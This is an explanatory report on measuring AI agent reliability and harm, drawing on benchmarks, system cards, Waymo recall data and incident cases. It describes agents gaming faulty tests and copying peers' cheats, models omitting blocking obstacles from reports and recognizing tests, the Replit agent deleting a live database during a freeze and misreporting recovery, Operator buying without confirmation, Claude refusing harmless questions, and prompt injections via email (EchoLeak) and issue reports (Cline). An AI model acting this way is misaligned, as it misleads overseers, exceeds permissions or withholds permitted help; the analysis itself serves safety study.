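They warn that high reliability doesn't guarantee safe behavior. An agent can be consistent, robust and realistic about its chances of success while pursuing something its user doesn't want. They also worry that companies will use good reliability scores to justify releasing a system too early.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

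A test of very simple questions shows more clearly how far a single score can mislead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times.

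The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each of the four variants. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

Some of this is arithmetic, since even a small error rate adds up over 16 answers. But the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better than the arithmetic predicts. It was right 97.8% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors kept falling on the same few questions. Asking it again hardly helped, since it got at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of questions. Across all the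 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from occasional errors.

Errors that recur on the same question are easier for a tester to find and fix, but they are also more useful to the fraudster, who can rely on the attack working every time. Each question belongs to a family of four near-copies. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any error had errors on only one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one wording of each request could easily miss the error.

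These percentages don't estimate everyday error rates, because a question got into the test only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. Individual volunteers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody tested the volunteers on repeats or variants.

The exam is also purely a test of reliability, since a wrong count of coffee mugs harms nobody. Safety measures can even lower a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a few of these harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, which reduced its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points. That scoring is fair from the perspective of a user who wants an answer, but the refusals didn't put anyone in danger.

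### Damage scored separately from success

To test for side effects, researchers have to give an agent something it can damage and check more than whether it completes the task. OS-Harm (2025) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It separates three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, instructions injected by an outsider, and the model's own errors on an honest request. It scores safety separately from task completion.

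Separating harm caused by criminal requests from harm caused by an agent's own mistakes is useful because the remedies differ. Training an agent to refuse criminal requests won't stop it from deleting the wrong folder for an honest user. An overall safety score could improve because the agent refuses more of those requests, even if it deletes the wrong folder as often as before.

Some reliability engineers would define reliability so that the damage counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as failures even when the output is correct. By that standard, the refund agent that cancels a connecting flight is unreliable if somebody has listed lost connections as a failure.

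Developers now run tests like these on new models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on an internal test that put agents in difficult business situations where they might delete data, reveal confidential information or share a dashboard too widely. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By these figures, Fable 5.1 produced them a little less than half as often as Sol.

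These are large improvements, but a buyer can't tell from a relative reduction how much damage to expect. If Sol had caused trouble in 20% of tasks, Astra would cause 220 incidents in 10,000 tasks, but if Sol's rate had been 2%, Astra would cause 22. The situations were also deliberately hard, so neither rate would apply in an ordinary office. And OpenAI ran the test during training, when it could still change the model in response to the results, so the model may do somewhat worse on situations its developers hadn't seen.

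Another test checked whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target its operator has authorized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The 48% applies to Sol without the commercial product's safeguards, so customers would presumably have seen a lower rate. The 0% is stronger evidence if it comes from more trials. For example, zero incidents in 100 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

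### Obstacles left out of the report

In November 2026 OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this behavior. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

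An invented case shows why this matters for safety. A flight is canceled at short notice, and an airline manager asks an agent to email all the passengers. The file with the addresses of a tour group of 40 is missing. The agent emails everyone else and reports that it has notified the passengers. It has deleted nothing and exceeded no permission, so a test that looks for improper actions would not flag it. Because the manager believes the report, the 40 people travel to the airport for nothing. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, someone could have fixed the problem with a few phone calls.

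A model can improve on one kind of safety test and get worse on another. A company that requires a person's approval before an agent acts might care more about improper actions, because the person has to catch them. A company that reads only the agent's summaries should probably care more about omissions.

The newer models otherwise scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, takes this as bad news. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so equal scores would mean that developers are losing ground.

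That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since a model may recognize a test and still behave as it would otherwise. But the worry is reasonable, because a model that behaves well only in tests would get the same score as one that always behaves well. Repeating a test without its artificial details would help testers tell the two apart, if they can find all the details that reveal that it is a test.

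### Agents that see each other's work

All of these experiments test one agent at a time. Companies increasingly use agents in groups, or swarms, whose members build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents in total, on whether agents in such groups pick up cheating from one another.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking the program was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. For example, the test might require the answer 7 when the right answer is 8. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the problem. An agent cheated if it wrote a program that gave the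 wrong answer required by the test.

Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record showing the programs its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If each agent in a team of 16 independently had a 7% chance of cheating in the opening round, 69% of such teams would produce at least one cheat. Once that cheat appeared as accepted, about 15 of the 16 agents would cheat in the next round. A tester who knew only the 7% figure might expect about one cheat per round. This is an unusually clear example of Leveson's point about components, because the models stay the same and only their surroundings change.

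A success rate would also have been misleading. Correct programs always failed the faulty test, so nearly every program that passed did so by cheating. As cheating spread, the share of accepted programs would have risen, and a manager might have mistaken the rise for progress.

#### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied the cheat. The label may have worked as permission, or the record may simply have shown agents a method that passed the check. When agents working alone learned that a program counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else's work, which supports the first explanation. When an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. This supports the second explanation, because a rejected cheat shows agents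 the method without giving them permission to use it.

Catching a violation isn't enough if other agents can still read it. Timing also matters. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat with no label, 20% of the agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, a fairly small drop for what would be a serious intervention in a real company.

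#### How far the result extends

Cheating did not always spread. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbors' work without labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in the rounds after Vaid planted a single cheater. On a different problem in the same experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that moved on to a new problem within one conversation were much more likely to cheat if an earlier cheat had been accepted (70% against 32%), but most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

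Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Several other models showed the same pattern, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the contagion isn't universal among AI agents. Claude models may not always resist it better than OpenAI models, though, since Vaid cites a study with a different setup in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

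Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating in a laboratory harms nobody, but in a company, a program that gives wrong answers and is marked "accepted" would be a hazard. The harm would depend on what the program does.

Pan and colleagues describe related results from other groups of agents. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so engineers can't estimate a group's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its members. In some hierarchies, unauthorized actions became more common with each added level of delegation, even as the agents completed more of their tasks. A company that added levels until task completion peaked could therefore end up with the least safe arrangement it had tried.

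### Simulated tools, model graders and foreseen harms

Researchers use simulated tools to avoid canceling real flights, but a simulation leaves out most of the consequences of an error. If a test agent cancels the wrong seat, the tester restores the database. On a real flight, the airline might sell the seat to someone else within minutes, and the passenger might miss a wedding. Researchers have to guess at consequences like these when they rate an error's severity, because the test doesn't include other customers or the passenger's plans.

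Using models as graders is another difficulty. GPT-4o, which judged safety in the Princeton study, is older than most of the models it judged. Kelly and colleagues used one model to mark answers and another company's model to review those marked wrong. The second model classed only 3% of these as possibly right, which is reassuring, but the review could not find wrong answers that the first model had marked right.

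Even a good grader has trouble with rare events. If agents break a rule in 1% of 10,000 runs, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs would flag 90 violations and 198 clean runs, so most of its flags would be wrong.

| True violation rate | Real violations caught | False alarms | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 200 | 2.1% |

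A tenfold improvement in the agents would look modest, because most of the violations the grader flags are false positives. People can check the flagged runs by hand, as long as there aren't too many. Missed violations are harder to deal with, since nobody has a reason to look at those runs. As models get safer, developers will need better graders to confirm the improvement.

Most of these tests also depend on a list of harms that someone anticipated. The Princeton airline rules forbid canceling anything the customer didn't ask to cancel, so if the refund agent canceled a connecting flight, a grader should flag it. But if the booking software canceled the connection automatically after the refund, the log would contain only a correct refund, and the grader would have nothing to flag.

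τ-bench partly addresses this problem by comparing the whole database with the state it should be in at the end of the task, so a missing flight counts as a failure even if no one has listed missing flights as a harm. This works because the benchmark's designers know every entry the database should contain. Nobody could write down the complete correct outcome for an agent that emails suppliers or manages a shared drive. Researchers have designed impact penalties to avoid such lists, but these have worked mostly in very small test environments.

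## What deployed systems have shown

Few AI systems in public use have records detailed enough to compare how well they usually work with how much harm they do. Robotaxis are an exception, because US regulators require their operators to report even minor crashes, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, also publishes how far its cars have driven.

By the end of June 2026, those cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate.

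On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In San Francisco, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

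### How both can be true

The 82% covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and the human figure also excludes freeways. Anyone who cites the 82% to argue against the freeway ban is therefore using evidence from different roads.

A freeway comparison would probably have missed the problem anyway, because it would count crashes. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). None led to a collision or an injury, so a crash rate would not distinguish these hazards from uneventful driving, however close the nearest worker was.

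Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 20% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance that none of the 11 ended in one. This calculation assumes the incidents were independent, but they may not have been, since several cars entered the same closure.

The street figures mostly reflect common kinds of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. That difference accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared to an expected 169. A car can handle intersections very well and still misread a row of traffic cones, which it encounters far less often.

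### How far to trust the 82%

The figure comes from Waymo and favors the company, but other researchers can check it because Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study's 68% reduction differs from Waymo's figure, but both reductions are large.

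Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The correction is reasonable, since robotaxi operators have to report every such crash. The reduction is also 82% for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which Waymo does not correct for underreporting.

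The comparison can miss crashes that a vehicle causes as a side effect of how it drives. If a driver swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits a lamppost, the crash doesn't count unless something also touches the Waymo. The human data have the same gap, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either, so the omission doesn't obviously favor either side.

Waymo also doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, and its software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, points out that many of the miles were recorded on a system that may now behave differently. Waymo replies that grouping versions together is normal in vehicle research and that recent miles make up most of the total. That is fair for a general estimate of benefit, but a fault in last month's software could hardly change an average over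 271 million miles.

In a September 2026 announcement, Waymo called its data "unequivocal", but on its methods page it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The evidence still strongly suggests that the cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do.

### Faults that came back after a repair

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a similar series of freeway incidents in the spring, before those in the fall. On April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

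The report gives two reasons why the cars entered closed lanes in freeway construction zones. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone. It also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might enter a closed lane to avoid one. Avoiding those hazards more reliably wouldn't have helped, because the avoidance itself took the cars into the closed lanes.

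New software changed the priorities, improved recognition and slowed a car down when it might be in a construction zone. Every affected car had the update by June 29, but in October the cars were entering closed lanes again.

Waymo has filed at least five recalls in less than a year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers the school-bus recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the flooding recall.

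| Filed | What the cars did | What happened with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on before its warning lights were off or its stop arm was in | The regulator is investigating violations, most of them after the update |
| May 2026 | On faster roads, might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane | Cars received an interim remedy |
| July 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Similar incidents followed in the fall |
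| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No permanent repair yet, so the cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals | Waymo finished the update on November 6, before filing |

A recall doesn't prove that a car is unusually dangerous, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will file more recalls than one that doesn't. Waymo can also update its whole fleet within weeks. The repeated failures are more worrying than the number of recalls because they suggest that Waymo's tests before each update did not include enough of the situations the cars later encountered.

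### What the average and the ban imply about acceptable risk

If the freeway cars injured one construction worker a month, that would add 12 injury crashes a year to a record with 841 fewer crashes than the human one. Someone who judges only by total injuries could easily accept this, especially if passengers would otherwise ride with human drivers.

The DMV treated a recurring, identifiable hazard as unacceptable even though Waymo's average safety record was good. Workers in a closed lane bear the risk without benefiting from the rides, and they rely on drivers to stay outside the cones. The ban also gives up little of the known benefit, because Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where it established its good record.

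The strongest objection to the ban is that it may send freeway passengers back to human drivers, who also crash into construction zones. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, but nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

Reimer thinks companies that want to expand must be "magnitudes safer" than people, not just somewhat safer. Waymo relies on a safety case and a review before each software release to show that its cars are safe enough, and doesn't present its crash comparison as proof. The software that drove into the closed lanes had presumably passed that review, so the incidents are evidence about the review as well as the cars.

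### Three cases of damage without an attacker

Language-model agents have no public record of this kind, so most evidence about them comes from individual cases.

#### A deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. SFist (2025) reported that his directions also required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

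The agent nevertheless had access to the production database, which holds the live records. During the freeze it ran commands that deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work. He recovered the data by hand. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, adds that the agent reportedly fabricated data and test results.

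The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model produces such an explanation afterward, and the same agent had just been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so that part doesn't depend on the agent's account.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving recovery and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The freeze had been only an instruction to the agent, but with separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze during development can damage only test data.

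#### An unwanted grocery order

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The agent had access to his account with a grocery delivery service, which had his credit card on file. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but the agent ordered the eggs without asking. With fees and a tip, they cost Fowler $31.43.

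The loss was trivial, but it would matter much more if an agent skipped the same confirmation before buying a plane ticket. A grader that checked only whether eggs were on their way would have given the agent a perfect score.

#### A hidden police officer

One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the car followed the officer's directions at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view. According to Rivers, the fault was that cars didn't stay stopped.

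A human driver would normally assume that an officer's stop signal still applies while a passing truck blocks the view. Waymo's software apparently stopped following the signal too soon. A test in which the officer remained visible would not have revealed this.

| Case | Instruction | Permission | Missing barrier | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent | Change nothing, and show proposed changes first | Run commands on the live database | Separation of test data from live data | Records lost until Lemkin recovered them |
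| Operator | Find cheap eggs | Use an account with a stored card | A confirmation step that always worked | $31.43 |
| Waymo car | Stop at the officer's signal | Cross intersections without a driver | Staying stopped while the officer was out of view | A collision |

In the first two cases, a hard limit outside the model would have prevented the damage with little downside. Replit could refuse write access during a freeze, and a shop could require the cardholder to approve each payment. The car is harder to restrict because it has to cross intersections. If it were banned from crossing whenever its view was partly blocked, it would get stuck in ordinary traffic.

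### Attacks on products in use

Security researchers often find a flaw in a product before anyone is known to have exploited it. Such a flaw is a hazard, but it is weak evidence of how often customers are harmed.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in the email. Confidential information could then leave the company without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything.

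Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers before the researchers published it in June 2025, and said no customers had been affected. The only known attack was the researchers' own experiment, but they ran it against a product that companies were already using, with its real safeguards in place. This made it much stronger evidence of danger to customers than an attack on a laboratory copy would have been.

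Copilot could have answered the employee's question correctly while it leaked the documents, so a success rate would have missed the leak.

In a 2026 case involving Cline, a programming assistant, somebody installed unwanted software on other people's computers. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public project page. In early February, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned that an attacker could plant instructions in a report and, through several further steps, obtain the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline.

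About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking. Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the several hours before Cline withdrew it. The credential appears to have been stolen through the weakness Khan had described, although outsiders can't be certain of every step.

OpenClaw is not malicious, so the attacker did far less damage than the same access allowed. Nothing separated the agent, which read text from strangers, from the credentials for releasing software. An agent that sorts problem reports doesn't need any route to those credentials.

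The two flaws also required different repairs. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak in one place before the public knew about it. Cline had to replace every exposed credential, and the attacker needed only one that still worked. A company can fix the flaw in its agent and still be vulnerable because of what the agent exposed earlier.

### What incident databases count

Several organizations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups news reports about the same event. The Replit deletion is incident 1152 and has five reports. If incidents are numbered roughly in order, the database had a little over 1,100 by July 2025. Stanford University's annual AI Index report counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

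That 56% increase in incidents from 2023 to 2024 doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use. The rate of incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if use doubled, but risen by 30% if use grew by a fifth. Nobody has a count of total use, so we can't tell which is closer. Waymo can calculate a rate for its cars because it knows how many miles they have driven.

The OECD's monitor searches news articles automatically, so it can cover more countries and events than volunteers could. But its count depends heavily on what editors find interesting. If they tire of stories about chatbots that give bad legal advice, the number of recorded cases will fall even if lawyers keep receiving such advice.

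#### Intentional and unintentional causes

The available figures on intent measure different things. About 9% of the incidents in Williams and Yampolskiy's review involved some malicious intent. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository (2024), which catalogues risks rather than incidents, classed 35% of its 777 entries as intentional and 37% as unintentional, with the rest unclear or unspecified.

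The MIT entries come from earlier lists of risks by researchers and organizations, and most don't describe events. If ten authors warn about AI-designed weapons, the repository can contain ten entries even though nobody has built one. So the 35% measures attention, and comparing it with the 9% can't show that attacks have become more common.

The "intentional" category also combines misuse of AI systems that work as designed, such as cloning a voice to trick a grandmother into sending money, with attacks on other people's AI systems, such as planting instructions in an email. Many recent incidents involve faked voices and videos, so the intentional share of the database is probably now well above 9%. But a company couldn't learn much about attacks on its own agents from a higher share.

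#### Events that never reach a database

Lemkin posted about the deletion to a large audience, and Replit's chief executive replied publicly. An accountant at a small firm who lost the same amount of data might have restored a backup and told nobody. The incident database contains the case that made a good story. The missing cases probably differ in other ways too, since people notice an empty database quickly but may take months to notice one wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

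In the refund agent example, a newspaper might well report the $80,000 fraud, while most of the 199 passengers with canceled connections would complain to the airline or rebook. A database built from news reports would then include the attack but omit the accidental cancellations.

Police never hear about nearly a third of injury crashes, even though people usually know when they have been in one. People may not notice when an AI agent fails, so the share of failures missing from records could be much larger. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep failures private, and no general rule requires them to publish every mistaken deletion or payment an agent makes.

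Incident totals also depend on counting rules. The spring and fall series of Waymo cars in closed lanes included at least 24 separate events. A database could record them as 24 incidents, one incident per construction site, or a single continuing problem. Differences between two databases' totals may therefore mostly reflect how their editors count.

### What observation adds to experiments, and what it leaves out

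Real use exposes systems to situations that testers didn't think of. Testers can easily add a hidden police officer to a simulation now that a car has caused a collision, but before the collision someone would have had to imagine that situation. In laboratory tests of destructive actions, researchers choose in advance most of what an agent can damage.

Real cases also show whether the damage can be undone. Lemkin got his data back by trying a method the agent had said wouldn't work. A test that stopped at the deletion would have recorded the same failure whether or not the data was recoverable. For a company deciding how much to spend on backups, recoverability matters more than the exact share of tests in which an agent deletes something.

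Real attackers, unlike participants in a competition, choose their own targets and goals. The person who attacked Cline, a programming tool, apparently used a weakness that a researcher had just published, and installed a fairly harmless program.

Observing deployed systems is a much worse way to measure how often attacks succeed. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many malicious emails reached Copilot users before the repair, so we can't calculate an attack success rate from "no customers affected". Zero known victims could mean that nobody tried, that the safeguards stopped every attempt, or that a successful theft left no trace. Competition organizers can distinguish between these possibilities because they record every attempt.

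The causes are often private as well. Unlike the Mars Polar Lander, AI products usually leave a record of what happened, but the company keeps it to itself. Even Waymo's fairly detailed recall report joins its two explanations for the spring incidents with "and/or", so a reader can't tell how many of the seven cars in the Bay Area failed to recognize the construction zone and how many recognized it but drove in anyway. The first fault requires better perception and the second requires different priorities. Outsiders would need the cars' logs to find out which was more common.
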